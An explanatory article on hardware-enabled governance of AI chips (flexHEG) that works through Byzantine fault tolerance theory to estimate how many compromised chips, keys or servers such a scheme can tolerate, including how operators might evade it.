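# How many compromised devices can a network of governed AI chips tolerate?

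## What is a network of governed AI chips, and what does it decide together?

A governed AI chip is an AI accelerator (a processor that trains and runs large AI models) whose hardware or firmware reports or restricts how its owner uses it. Several groups of researchers have proposed such chips so that the hardware itself could check compliance with rules on computing power, such as a cap on the size of a training run. A network of governed chips consists of many such chips, spread across many owners and perhaps many countries, plus the servers and signing-key holders that the scheme relies on. Some of these devices and keys will fail, and some will fall into the hands of people who mean to cheat. How many failures and compromises the scheme can tolerate depends on what its members have to decide together.

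### Why computing power

A chip is a physical object that its maker can refuse to sell, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that very few firms control the supply of chips. Nvidia leads in design, TSMC leads in fabrication, and ASML and a few others make the machinery. As of 2023, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, so rules aimed at them would affect little else.

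Computing power also leaves traces, such as a large electricity bill, and it can be counted. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it puts extra duties on the developer. But developers report this figure themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical means of checking it. Checking is harder still between rival states, since there may be no inspector whom both would let into their data centres.

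### What a governed chip contains

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a design meant to fill that gap. The idea came from David "davidad" Dalrymple. A short memo of August 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), called for prototypes. A three-part study commissioned by the British research funder ARIA followed in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues including Dalrymple (2025), gives the overview. The second part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Petrie and Aarne (2025), covers the engineering.

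In Dalrymple's original vision, each chip would enforce an internationally agreed set of rules by itself, and no authority would need to know who owned the chip or where it was. The 2025 overview relaxes this, at least for early versions, because a chip cannot observe malicious intent and the scheme would need almost flawless tamper protection before anyone had tried it in the field. Petrie and colleagues also allow for chips that only report, and they expect occasional physical inspections, which require a register of owners and locations. This affects how much compromise the network can tolerate, because an inspector may still find a broken chip, whereas the original vision had no backup if the hardware failed.

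One of the two main parts of a flexHEG device is the guarantee processor, a small processor beside the AI chip that checks the chip's work against the agreed rules. In the most robust variant, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, all data and instructions must pass through the guarantee processor on their way to the AI chip, so it can block a forbidden job as well as record it. It can be far slower than the AI chip because it can recompute just a sample of the results. For example, recomputing the work of one of an Nvidia Blackwell chip's 192 main processing blocks would take roughly 1/192 of that chip's computing power. Because the guarantee processor is small and simple, its makers could also publish its design so that a rival state's engineers could look for backdoors.

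The secure enclosure is the casing around both processors. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors and its own power source. When it detects an intrusion, it wipes the secret keys or permanently disables the AI chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses.

These parts support two functions, attestation and expiring licences. An attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs. The device signs with a private key stored inside it, so anyone else who obtains that key can make statements in the device's name. Under expiring licences, the guarantee processor lets the AI chip run only while it holds a valid, signed permission, which it might need to renew every three months or so. Licences expire because the owner controls everything that reaches the chip and could block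 an order to stop, but cannot forge a new licence. Each licence can also name the oldest version of the rules it will accept, which keeps owners from ignoring updates. A chip whose licence lapses might shut down, or fall back on a "baseline ruleset" that still allows small clusters or workloads known to be safe.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes replacing the single guarantee processor with thousands of independent security blocks in each accelerator, so that an attacker would have to get past many of them.

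### Four joint decisions

A chip on its own can check its own work, but most rules of interest concern many chips, or many governments, at once.

People have the most influence over the decision to accept a rule or a licence. A guarantee processor installs an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it, which is called k-of-n approval. In an international scheme, those parties would be states or blocs. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within a permitted range. An update can also change who signs the next one. Each chip checks the signatures separately and follows the result, without taking part in the approval.

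Admitting chips to a cluster matters because training a large model takes thousands of accelerators that exchange data constantly. In the flexHEG protocol, the operator first declares which devices will communicate. Each guarantee processor then looks up the public keys of the devices it will send to, generates a session key for its own outgoing data, and sends that key, encrypted, to those devices alone. A chip outside the declared group cannot read the data, and a rule could use the same mechanism to cap the size of a cluster. Admission therefore involves both the chips and whoever vouches for the public keys. The keys may be verified through an approval server that sees every configuration or through a table stored on each device. For the table, Petrie and Aarne propose that every party that monitors manufacturing publish its own copy for comparison.

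The chips add up the work done across the network almost entirely by themselves. Each guarantee processor keeps a log of the FLOP performed by every chip whose output could have influenced its own data. It attaches the log to whatever it sends, and the receiving processor merges it into its own, keeping the higher figure for each chip. Outsiders are needed only for data that enters from elsewhere, which an auditor may have to vouch for because an earlier computation could be hidden in what looks like ordinary training data.

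To confirm a chip's location, landmark servers at known places each send it a cryptographic challenge and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the device holding the chip's key is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough. Petrie and colleagues propose that chips accept landmarks run by several different states, so that no one state could disable chips by manipulating its own landmarks. How many dishonest landmarks this check can tolerate depends on where the landmarks are as well as how many there are.

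The chips do not vote in any of these four, as the flexHEG studies describe them. This matters because the best-known limit in the theory of unreliable networks, that agreement can fail once a third of the nodes send false messages, is a result about machines that vote.

### How a device goes wrong

A compromised device is a chip, server or other node that an attacker controls, or whose secret key the attacker holds. The term covers quite different conditions:

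- A silent device has stopped responding, which engineers call a crash fault. It is the ordinary case. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators, 466 interruptions occurred in 54 days, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. Silence is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Petrie and Aarne still suggest that each chip regularly send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate the chips that miss it.
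- A lying device still responds, but with false information, perhaps because someone has reset its FLOP counter. It may even send conflicting signed statements to different parties (equivocation). A failure in which a node may do anything at all is a Byzantine fault.
- A device with a copied key may itself work perfectly. The trouble is elsewhere, in some other machine that signs statements in its name and has no guarantee processor behind it.
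- A diverted device works as designed but is in the wrong place or the wrong hands. Thieves might also take AI chips out of the supply chain before anyone has fitted the guarantee processor.
- A backdoored device was faulty when it left the factory. States under a treaty would probably want a part in designing the hardware, and Petrie and Aarne worry that one of them could use that position to plant a subtle weakness, such as an enclosure that gives way to one particular laser attack.

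Backdoors may be the worst of these for a treaty. Ansari argues that even a state laboratory cannot economically open and edit thousands of chips one at a time, but a backdoor added at the design or foundry stage spreads through a whole production run. One defence is to put guarantee processors from three manufacturers in each device and have them vote, though Petrie and Aarne mention in a footnote that a single bad processor might then be able to sabotage the use of the chip.

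Some attacks need no compromised chip. An operator can run a hidden cable between two clusters it has declared separate, restructure a forbidden workload until the checking software classes it as permitted, or steal the keys that authorise licences.

### Covert and overt adversaries

How many devices an attacker can risk compromising depends a lot on whether it has to hide the compromise. A covert adversary cheats only where it expects to escape detection, while an overt adversary breaks the rules openly.

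Companies under domestic regulation would cheat covertly. Petrie and Aarne expect such a company to involve only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers, and to tamper only with as many chips as it could plausibly report as lost. Their example of a large deception, Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, involved dozens of employees. A state that has signed a treaty in which chips only report would also cheat covertly, because if it were willing to break the treaty openly, it would have no reason to fake the reports. It could assign hundreds of specialists to the task, but it would still risk detection by inspections and foreign intelligence.

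If the chips are supposed to enforce the rules, an adversary may act openly. A government that renounces the agreement can set thousands of engineers to work on the chips it already owns, without needing to hide broken seals. This is why Petrie and Aarne regard a tamper-evident enclosure as sufficient for verification but want a tamper-responsive one for enforcement. They also concede that nation-state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, at a cost per device that outsiders cannot estimate well. The same network can therefore tolerate quite different numbers of compromised devices depending on whether the attacker has to stay hidden.

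### Corrupting a decision and escaping one

Suppose seven states agree to cap training runs at 10^26 FLOP and require five signatures for any change. An attacker who steals five of the signing keys can corrupt the states' decision by issuing an update that raises the cap tenfold. Every governed chip will accept the update, including chips that nobody has tampered with, because the signatures are valid.

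Another attacker opens the enclosures of 10,000 of its own chips, cuts out the guarantee processors, and trains a model past the cap without attacking the keys. It has evaded a decision that the network made correctly. The rule is still the one the seven states wrote, and all the other chips still enforce it.

Corrupting this rule takes five keys, and escaping it takes enough chips to finish the forbidden run in a useful time. Neither number grows with the size of the network. If the run needs 10,000 chips, that is 0.1% of a network of ten million. A guarantee that holds as long as fewer than a third of the devices are compromised could therefore be sound and still not stop an attacker from escaping the rule.

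### How much of this exists

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates twenty governance mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or production systems, and "near-term" ones need only further engineering. "Requires R&D" mechanisms are plausible ideas without a working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts without a clear route to implementation. The mechanisms closest to the four joint decisions are rated as follows.

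| Joint decision | Closest mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a rule or licence | Multiparty cryptographic control of training runs | Speculative |
| Admitting chips to a cluster | Networking limits built into the chip | Speculative (limits imposed from outside the chip: near-term) |
| Adding up work | On-chip metering of FLOP | Requires R&D |
| Confirming location | Timing replies from landmark servers | Near-term in software; requires R&D with strong tamper resistance |

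The assessment in the top row looks too harsh for the cryptography alone. Ordinary devices already refuse firmware without the manufacturer's signature, and Petrie and Aarne extend this check to several signers in about twenty lines of pseudocode. The missing parts, according to Ansari, are how the parties would manage their keys, what happens when a signatory fails to respond, and who gets to be a signatory.

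Ansari also rates flexHEG's verifiable claims as "requires R&D", about three months after the 2024 memo's hoped-for date for compelling prototypes. That rating may be slightly severe, since Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that uses high-resolution power measurements, though measuring a chip's power draw falls far short of controlling its data path. Where sources disagreed, Ansari followed the more cautious one, and some of the evidence is now dated. For example, the claim that confidential computing on Nvidia's chips (hardware isolation with attestation) does not extend to jobs spread over several GPUs comes from the April 2025 flexHEG overview.

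More commercial accelerators now support running AI workloads in hardware-isolated environments. *EnclaveX* (2026), a system for running workloads this way, lists Nvidia's H100, H200 and newer GB200 among them. Tamper protection is less well established. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets requirements for facilities facing nation-state attackers, calls for buyers to specify attestation and tamper protection in their contracts before a chip's design goes to the factory, so buyers evidently cannot assume chips will have these features. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes an alternative to governed chips, which is to record hashes (short digital fingerprints) of all data entering or leaving a cluster. It estimates that 100,000 GPUs producing 200 million tokens a second would output about 40 gigabytes a second, which off-the-shelf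 hardware can handle.

Even after a design is finished, governed chips would take years to replace older ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the changes into the leading accelerators would take one to four years, and that the older generation would remain useful for frontier work for a further 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a manufacturer started in October 2026, the changeover would come between mid-2030 and late 2034. Retrofitted parts or new firmware could come sooner but would be less secure. In the meantime, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, older chips would keep running with limited guarantees or none, and an attacker who could collect enough of them would not need to compromise any device.

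## How many lying nodes can a voting network tolerate?

In the flexHEG design, the servers behind the chips may have to vote, although the chips themselves do not. Suppose seven states jointly keep the register of public keys that shows which chips are genuine, and each state runs its own copy. The copies have to match, or a chip could pass the check in one country and fail it in another. The states could compare copies by hand while changes are rare, but once chips join and leave the register every day, the servers need an automatic way to agree on each change that works even if some of the servers lie.

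Computer scientists have studied this problem since about 1980, and the one-third limit comes from that work. That limit depends on whether nodes sign their messages and how reliably the messages arrive, and other assumptions give very different limits.

### The agreement problem

A majority vote fails if a lying node can send different votes to different nodes. Suppose five servers vote on whether to delete a chip from the register. A and B vote to delete it, and C and D vote to keep it. The fifth server, E, tells A and B that it votes to delete, but tells C and D that it votes to keep. A and B count three votes to two for deletion, while C and D count three to two against. All four have counted correctly, but A and B now delete the chip from their copies of the register while C and D keep it in theirs.

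*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) defines agreement for a network of n nodes, of which at most f are faulty and nobody knows which. Each node starts with a value, such as a vote or a clock reading. By exchanging messages, all the honest nodes must arrive at the same list of n values, and the entry for each honest node must be the value it started with. The entry for a faulty node can be anything, as long as every honest node has the same entry. In the example above, the honest servers could record E's vote as either "delete" or "keep", provided all four recorded the same one.

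Two years later Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, reduced this to the case of a single sender. They imagined a commander who sends an order to his lieutenants, any of whom, like the commander himself, may be a traitor. (The army in the story is Byzantine, hence the name of the fault.) A solution must meet two conditions:

- All honest receivers act on the same order.
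- If the sender is honest, every honest receiver acts on the order it sent.

Nodes that can do this for one sender can repeat it for each voter and then count the votes. Lamport and colleagues also made the generous assumptions that every message arrives intact, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver can tell when an expected message is missing.

### Why three nodes cannot survive one liar

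A system of three processors cannot tolerate one faulty processor if the messages are unsigned. According to Lamport's later note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, people generally assumed before 1980 that it could. In a system with one sender and two receivers, A and B, the sender gives each receiver an order, "keep" or "delete", and the receivers then tell each other what they heard. Three cases, each with one liar, show why this system can fail.

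1. B lies. The honest sender tells both receivers "keep", but B tells A that the sender said "delete". Since the sender is honest, the second condition obliges A to keep the chip.
2. A lies. The honest sender tells both receivers "delete", but A tells B that the sender said "keep". The second condition obliges B to delete the chip.
3. The sender lies. It tells A "keep" and B "delete", and both receivers truthfully report what they heard.

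In case 3, A receives "keep" from the sender and "delete" from B, as in case 1. A can't tell the two cases apart, so it keeps the chip in both. B receives "delete" from the sender and "keep" from A, as in case 2, so it deletes the chip. Two honest nodes have acted on different orders, which breaks the first condition. Any rule that made A and B agree in case 3 would fail in case 1 or case 2.

A and B could not settle this by exchanging more messages, even over endless rounds. Lamport and colleagues call their own version of the argument nonrigorous, warn readers to be very suspicious of such reasoning, and refer to the 1980 paper for a proof. That proof covers reports of any length ("B says that A says that the sender said ..."). To show that extra rounds don't help, it constructs three complete exchanges. A receives the same messages in two of them, and B receives the same messages in two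 of them.

The result for larger networks follows by simulation. Suppose a protocol let 99 nodes tolerate 33 liars. Divide the nodes into three groups of 33, and let each of three computers simulate one group. If one computer lies, at most 33 of the simulated nodes lie, so the protocol still works. The three computers could then tolerate one liar among them, which is impossible. The same argument applies to any network of n nodes with f liars where n ≤ 3f, so agreement with unsigned messages needs n ≥ 3f + 1. A network of 100 nodes can therefore tolerate at most 33 liars.

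The limit is the same if nodes need only agree approximately. Lamport and colleagues considered generals who need only attack within ten minutes of one another. Any method that achieved this would also give exact agreement, because a commander could send "1:00" to mean attack and "2:00" to mean retreat, and the lieutenants could recover the order from an approximate time.

With four nodes and one liar, two rounds of messages are enough. The sender gives its order to three receivers, each of them passes on what it heard to the other two, and each then acts on the majority of the three reports it holds. If one of the receivers is the liar, each honest receiver still has two correct reports out of three. If the sender is the liar, all three receivers are honest and relay exactly what they heard, so they hold the same three reports and reach the same result. (If the three reports all differ,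 they fall back on an order fixed in advance.)

The method extends to any network with n ≥ 3f + 1, but it takes f + 1 rounds and many messages. Lamport and colleagues' formula for the number of messages, (n − 1)(n − 2)...(n − f − 1), gives 120 for seven nodes with two liars and roughly 10^65 for 100 nodes with 33. Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, found a method whose message count grows only as the fifth power of n, but it takes 4f + 4 rounds.

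### What signatures change

The three-node proof works only because a receiver can misreport what the sender said. Digital signatures prevent this. In case 3, A can forward the sender's signed "keep" to B, and B can forward the signed "delete" to A. Both then hold contradictory orders that only the sender could have signed, so they know the sender is lying and fall back on the default.

The sender could still try to cheat by giving both receivers a signed "keep" in the first round, then waiting until the second and last round to send B alone a signed "delete", which leaves B no time to warn A. Dolev and Strong's protocol blocks this by counting signatures. Each node that relays an order adds its own signature, and a node accepts an order in round k only if the order carries the signatures of k different nodes. B ignores the late "delete" because it has only the sender's signature, and an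 order needs two in the second round.

To tolerate up to f liars, the protocol runs for f + 1 rounds. An order that a node accepts in the final round carries f + 1 signatures, so at least one signer was honest. That honest node had already seen the order in an earlier round and sent it to everyone. So if one honest node accepts an order, they all do. The one-third limit does not apply, and the protocol works for any number of liars. Even if 98 of 100 nodes lie, the other two will still agree.

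This would take 99 rounds. Dolev and Strong proved that no protocol can guarantee agreement in f rounds or fewer, even with signatures, and even if the faulty nodes only fail to pass messages on. According to Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a research blog on distributed computing, the protocol also requires that all nodes know one another's public keys, that nobody can forge a signature, and that the nodes work in lock-step, with each round's messages arriving before the next round begins.

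### Outside observers need an honest majority

Dolev and Strong's protocol guarantees that its participants agree, but a chip that looks up the register, or an inspector who consults it a year later, is not a participant. *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right* (Sridhar, Tas and colleagues, 2024) traces an apparent contradiction in the literature to this difference. Some results tolerate 99% dishonest nodes, while others rule out anything above 50%, seemingly in the same setting. The 99% results assume that whoever reads the outcome has been watching from the beginning and can pass messages on to others.

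Suppose 50 of 100 servers are dishonest, and a chip only listens. For the system to keep working, the chip has to accept what the 50 honest servers tell it, whatever the other 50 claim. But the chip cannot tell which 50 are honest, so it must also accept a false history that the dishonest servers invent, with valid signatures and plausible dates. They can also invent two histories and show each to a different chip. Sridhar and colleagues call this a split-brain attack, and it works once half of the servers are dishonest.

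An observer who had been present throughout could have noticed that the false history arrived late. A newcomer receives both histories at once and cannot tell when each message was first sent. However, Sridhar and colleagues show that observers who watch all the time but cannot send messages do no better than newcomers, because a liar can still show each of them a different history and they cannot compare what they received.

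The honest-majority limit can apply even when no node lies. Another Decentralized Thoughts post compares crashes with omission faults, in which nodes fail to send or receive some of their messages. When outside clients use the service, a synchronous network can survive the crash of all but one of its nodes, but it can survive omission faults only if they affect fewer than half. The owner of a data centre can cause omission faults in governed chips by filtering the traffic on a cable, without opening any device.

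### What happens when messages may be late

Every result so far assumes that messages arrive within a known time. Distributed-systems theory has three main models of timing:

- In a synchronous network, there is a known upper bound on how long a message takes. A node that has heard nothing by then can conclude that the sender is faulty.
- In a partially synchronous network, messages may be late or lost for an unknown period, after which they arrive within a bound. In another version, a bound always exists but nobody knows what it is.
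- In an asynchronous network, every message arrives eventually, but there is no bound at all.

In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer proved that the one-third limit returns in a partially synchronous network, even if the nodes sign all their messages. Their proof again compares three cases. Suppose that a protocol could tolerate 33 liars among 99 servers, which are split into three groups of 33 called P, Q and R.

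1. All the servers propose "keep", and the servers in R have crashed. P and Q must decide without R, because the protocol is supposed to survive 33 faults. They must decide "keep", since R might be alive and merely slow, in which case everyone is honest and everyone has proposed "keep".
2. All the servers propose "delete", and the servers in P have crashed. By the same reasoning, Q and R decide "delete".
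3. P proposes "keep", R proposes "delete", and the servers in Q are liars. They behave towards P as they did in case 1, and towards R as they did in case 2. The network delays all messages between P and R until both groups have decided.

P cannot distinguish case 3 from case 1, so it decides "keep". R cannot distinguish it from case 2, so it decides "delete". Signatures do not prevent this because the servers in Q sign both sets of statements with their own keys, and no forgery takes place. P and R would discover the equivocation as soon as they compared messages, but by then both have acted. In a synchronous network they would wait out the known delay first. Here there is no safe moment to stop waiting, since a group that has crashed will never reply. (If each server contained trusted hardware that refused to sign two conflicting statements, Q could not play both parts.)

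If nodes can crash but never lie, a partially synchronous network can tolerate crashes in fewer than half of them (n ≥ 2f + 1). The proof needs only two groups of nodes, each of which decides on its own because it assumes the other has crashed.

If nodes have no clocks and messages can take any length of time to arrive, no deterministic protocol (one that makes no random choices) can guarantee a decision when even one node may stop without warning. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved this in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, even for nodes that never lie and a network that delivers every message intact.

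The first step is to show that some starting position leaves the outcome open. Suppose none does. Then one starting position always leads to "keep" and another always leads to "delete". We can turn the first into the second by changing one node's proposal at a time, so at some point a single change flips the outcome. But if the node whose proposal changed crashes before sending anything, the others cannot tell the positions before and after the change apart, and have to decide the same way in both. So at least one of those two positions leaves the outcome open.

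In the second step, Fischer and colleagues prove that from any position where the outcome is open, and for any message waiting to arrive, some order of events delivers that message and still leaves the outcome open. An unlucky or malicious schedule can repeat this indefinitely, so that every message eventually arrives but the nodes never decide.

This result limits availability but does not force the nodes to decide wrongly. Fischer and colleagues suggest settling for a protocol that finishes with probability 1. Dwork and colleagues instead designed protocols that never let two honest nodes disagree, however badly the network behaves, and that reach a decision once the network becomes reliable. According to Bravo, Chockler and Gotsman (2024), in *Liveness and latency of Byzantine state-machine replication*, protocols that tolerate Byzantine faults often work this way, though it is still hard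 to ensure that they finish once the network is reliable.

### Two limits that trade against each other

In most of these protocols, a decision counts once a certain number of nodes, the quorum, have voted for it. The size of the quorum, q, sets two limits.

For integrity, suppose that two conflicting decisions each collect q votes from n nodes. The two sets of voters must overlap in at least 2q − n nodes. An honest node never votes for both decisions, so the conflict requires at least 2q − n Byzantine nodes. Integrity therefore holds with up to 2q − n − 1 Byzantine nodes. Pease and colleagues used this kind of overlap argument in 1980.

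The worst that Byzantine nodes can do to availability is refuse to vote. The honest nodes must be able to fill the quorum on their own, so availability holds with up to n − q Byzantine nodes.

If n = 100 and q = 67, integrity holds with up to 2 × 67 − 100 − 1 = 33 liars, and availability with up to 100 − 67 = 33, which is the familiar one-third limit. With 34 liars, the 66 honest nodes could split evenly, and the liars could vote with both sides, giving each 33 + 34 = 67 votes. With 33 liars, two quorums would need 34 honest votes each, or 68 in total, but there are only 67 honest nodes.

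Raising the quorum to 80 preserves integrity with up to 2 × 80 − 100 − 1 = 59 liars, well over half of the network. But availability now holds with at most 20 silent nodes, so 21 are enough to stop all decisions. The integrity limit plus twice the availability limit always equals n − 1, so raising the availability limit by one node lowers the integrity limit by two.

A network can tolerate more lying nodes when messages reliably arrive within a known delay. Sridhar and colleagues show that in such a synchronous network, a suitable protocol preserves integrity for outside observers as long as fewer than q nodes are Byzantine. Each honest voter passes on what it voted for, and everyone waits out the delay before treating a decision as final, so any conflict would be discovered in time. Integrity can then fail only if a quorum has no honest member.

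| Quorum out of 100 | Availability holds up to | Integrity holds up to (messages may be late) | Integrity holds up to (known delay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | 1 | 50 |
| 67 | 33 | 33 | 66 |
| 80 | 20 | 59 | 79 |
| 90 | 10 | 79 | 89 |

The simple majority rule in the first row is sound in a synchronous network. If messages can be late, two liars among 100 nodes are enough to get conflicting decisions approved. When the 98 honest nodes split evenly and the liars vote with both sides, each decision gets 49 + 2 = 51 votes.

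These limits apply to conflicting decisions. To pass a decision that no honest node supports, the liars must fill the quorum by themselves, which takes 67 or 80 of them in the two worked examples. The integrity limit is lower because the liars can also use votes that honest nodes cast in good faith.

### PBFT, the practical protocol

Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT), which Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov presented in 1999, made this theory practical. Most earlier work either showed what was possible in principle but was too inefficient to use, or relied on known message delays. Castro and Liskov thought that relying on known delays was dangerous against an intelligent adversary. In some earlier systems, an attacker could slow down honest nodes until the others judged them faulty and expelled them, which is usually easier than taking the nodes over.

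To tolerate f lying nodes, PBFT uses 3f + 1 nodes and a quorum of 2f + 1, so a network of 100 nodes tolerates 33 liars with a quorum of 67. One node acts as leader. A change to the register would go through as follows.

1. Someone asks the leader for the change. The leader gives the request a serial number and sends it to all the other nodes.
2. Each node tells all the others which request it has received under that number. A node proceeds once 67 nodes, including itself and the leader, have named the same request.
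3. Each node then announces to all the others that it has seen this agreement. When a node holds 67 such announcements, it carries out the change and replies to whoever asked for it.
4. The person or device that made the request accepts the result after 34 matching replies, since at least one of the 34 must be honest.

The second step prevents a dishonest leader from giving the same serial number to two different requests. If 34 honest nodes receive one request and 33 receive the other, the 33 liars can bring the first to 67 votes but the second only to 66. The third step guards against a leader failing halfway through. Any 67 nodes that a new leader consults will include at least 34 of the 67 that made the announcement. At least one of those 34 is honest and will report the request, so the new leader cannot give its number to another request unnoticed.

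PBFT uses clocks only to decide when to replace a leader that seems to have stalled. If the clocks are wrong or the network is slow, the nodes may change leaders needlessly and make no progress, but they will not contradict each other. Castro and Liskov's later journal version, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, describes the algorithm as safe even in asynchronous environments such as the Internet. PBFT was also fast enough to use. In their 1999 tests, a file system running on it was only 3% slower than a standard one without replication.

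The protocol suits a committee of servers far better than a network of chips. Every node sends a message to every other node, so 100 nodes exchange about 10,000 messages in the second step alone, and ten million chips would need about 10^14. The guarantee that 100 servers can tolerate 33 liars also assumes that servers fail for separate reasons, but a bug in software they all run could affect all 100 at once. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog review of the 1999 paper, mentions separately written versions of the software as a partial remedy, but notes that different programmers tend to make similar mistakes.

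### Which limit applies to governed chips

The table below lists the limits. The last column gives the largest number of faulty nodes that a network of 100 can tolerate while keeping both integrity and availability.

| Assumptions | Limit | Source | Out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned messages, known delay | n ≥ 3f + 1 | Pease and colleagues; Lamport and colleagues | 33 |
| Signed messages, known delay, only the participants need the result | any f < n | Dolev and Strong | 99 |
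| Signed messages, known delay, outsiders who only listen | f < n/2 | Sridhar and colleagues | 49 |
| Messages may be late for an unknown time, signed or not | n ≥ 3f + 1 | Dwork and colleagues | 33 |
| Messages may be late for an unknown time, nodes crash but never lie | n ≥ 2f + 1 | Dwork and colleagues | 49 |
| No limit on delay, nodes crash but never lie | no deterministic protocol is sure to finish | Fischer and colleagues | 0 |

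The fourth row, with a limit of one third, is the safest choice for servers that support governed chips in hostile or air-gapped data centres. The rows that assume a known delay are hard to justify there, because the adversary partly controls the delay. The owner of a data centre controls its cables, and a state can cut or slow the links to its neighbours. If the protocol treats a late message as proof of a fault, an attacker can make an honest server count as faulty by delaying its messages. The limit of 49 or 99 would still be mathematically correct, but the attacker would reach it without compromising that many servers.

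An air-gapped data centre has no connection to outside networks, so someone has to carry messages in and out. If a courier calls once a month, the delay could be treated as bounded at one month, but a protocol that relies on that bound must wait at least a month before each decision. Dolev and Strong's protocol would need 34 monthly rounds, nearly three years, to allow for 33 liars. The bound would also fail the first time a guard turned the courier away. A chip behind an air gap can only read what someone brings it, so it is the kind of silent observer for which the 99-out-of-100 result does not hold.

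States might reasonably assume a known maximum delay between servers that they run in their own buildings and connect by several independent links. With a quorum of 67, that assumption would raise the integrity limit from 33 to 66. But relying on it would make the register least trustworthy in a crisis, when states are most likely to interfere with one another's communications. I would rather the proposals were designed for a limit of 33, with the higher limit as extra protection in calm periods.

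Even the fourth row's guarantee is too strong for air-gapped data centres. It assumes partial synchrony, meaning that messages eventually get through, but the owner of such a data centre can block them permanently. No protocol can then keep the chips inside informed, although the quorum still prevents them from accepting conflicting decisions. Expiring licences are the remedy for blocked messages, but they also make the availability of the voting servers much more important, because a group that blocks decisions for longer than a licence lasts can shut down law-abiding owners too.

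For that reason, using one quorum for every decision would probably be a mistake. In a group of seven servers, a quorum of five gives correct results with up to two lying servers and keeps working with up to two silent ones. A quorum of six gives correct results with up to four liars but stops working if two servers are silent. The higher quorum makes sense for adding a key to the register, because a false entry could admit a fake chip and a week's delay does little harm. For routine licence renewals, it would let any two of the seven states switch off everyone's chips by withholding their votes.

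## Does tamper-resistant hardware raise that limit?

The proofs behind the one-third limit all rely on compromised nodes telling one group "keep" and another group "delete". Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012), in *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement*, attribute the gap between needing n > 3f nodes and needing n > 2f to this equivocation. If every node heard every message over one broadcast channel, an honest majority would be enough. Servers in seven countries share no such channel, but a small tamper-resistant module in each server could also prevent equivocation, as long as nobody breaks the modules.

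### A counter that only goes up

The module holds a private key and a counter. To send a vote, a server passes it to its module, which raises the counter by one and signs the vote and the new number together. The module has no function for lowering the counter or for signing a second message under an old number. The other servers ignore any message without such a signature, and they read each server's messages in numerical order, without gaps.

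Suppose again that server E wants to tell A and B that it votes to delete a chip from the register, and C and D that it votes to keep it. Its module numbers the "delete" message 12 and the "keep" message 13. C and D will not read message 13 until they have seen message 12, which shows them that E voted to delete. If E withholds message 12, C and D stop at message 11 and ignore everything E sends afterwards. E can still stop sending messages or cast a bad vote, but it cannot make two groups act on different votes.

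Bessani, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *Vivisecting the Dissection*, trace the saving in servers to a 2004 design whose trusted component spanned all the servers. Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007), in *Attested Append-Only Memory*, then gave each server a separate module, A2M, which keeps a log. A server can add entries but cannot change existing ones, and anyone can request a signed statement of what the log holds at a given position. Each request includes a fresh random number, so the server cannot answer with an old statement.

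Chun and colleagues built two variants of PBFT on this module. In the first, servers log only the requests they have agreed to carry out. With 100 servers, this variant stops working if more than 33 are faulty, as PBFT does, but clients never accept conflicting answers with up to 66 faulty servers. In the second variant, servers log every protocol message before sending it, and the system keeps working without clients accepting conflicting answers with up to 49 of the 100 servers faulty. A file system running on the second variant was about 4% slower than on ordinary PBFT, although that test used a software version of the module.

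Levin, Douceur and colleagues (2009) feared that designers would be reluctant to rely on a log, which takes up storage and can fill up, so in *TrInc* they reduced the module to little more than a counter and a key. Each signed statement gives the counter's old and new values, so a reader can see whether any numbers are missing. The device needs no information about the computer it serves and could plug into a USB port. Its maker gives it a unique key pair and a certificate that the key belongs to a genuine device. Levin and colleagues leave the form of certification open but mention an authority that oversees production as one possibility.

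In 2013 Veronese, Correia and colleagues, in *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, presented a protocol called MinBFT, whose module has only two functions. One numbers and signs a message, and the other checks a number that another server's module has issued. With seven servers, of which up to three may be faulty, a change to the register takes two steps:

1. The leader's module numbers the change, and the leader sends it to the other servers.
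2. Each server has its own module sign a message of agreement and sends that to all the others. A server carries out the change once it holds four such messages.

MinBFT can leave out the step in which PBFT's servers compare what the leader told each of them.

### Why 2f + 1 servers are then enough

As before, the quorum size q can be at most n − f, and two quorums share at least 2q − n servers. Without modules, at least one of the shared servers must be honest, so n ≥ 3f + 1.

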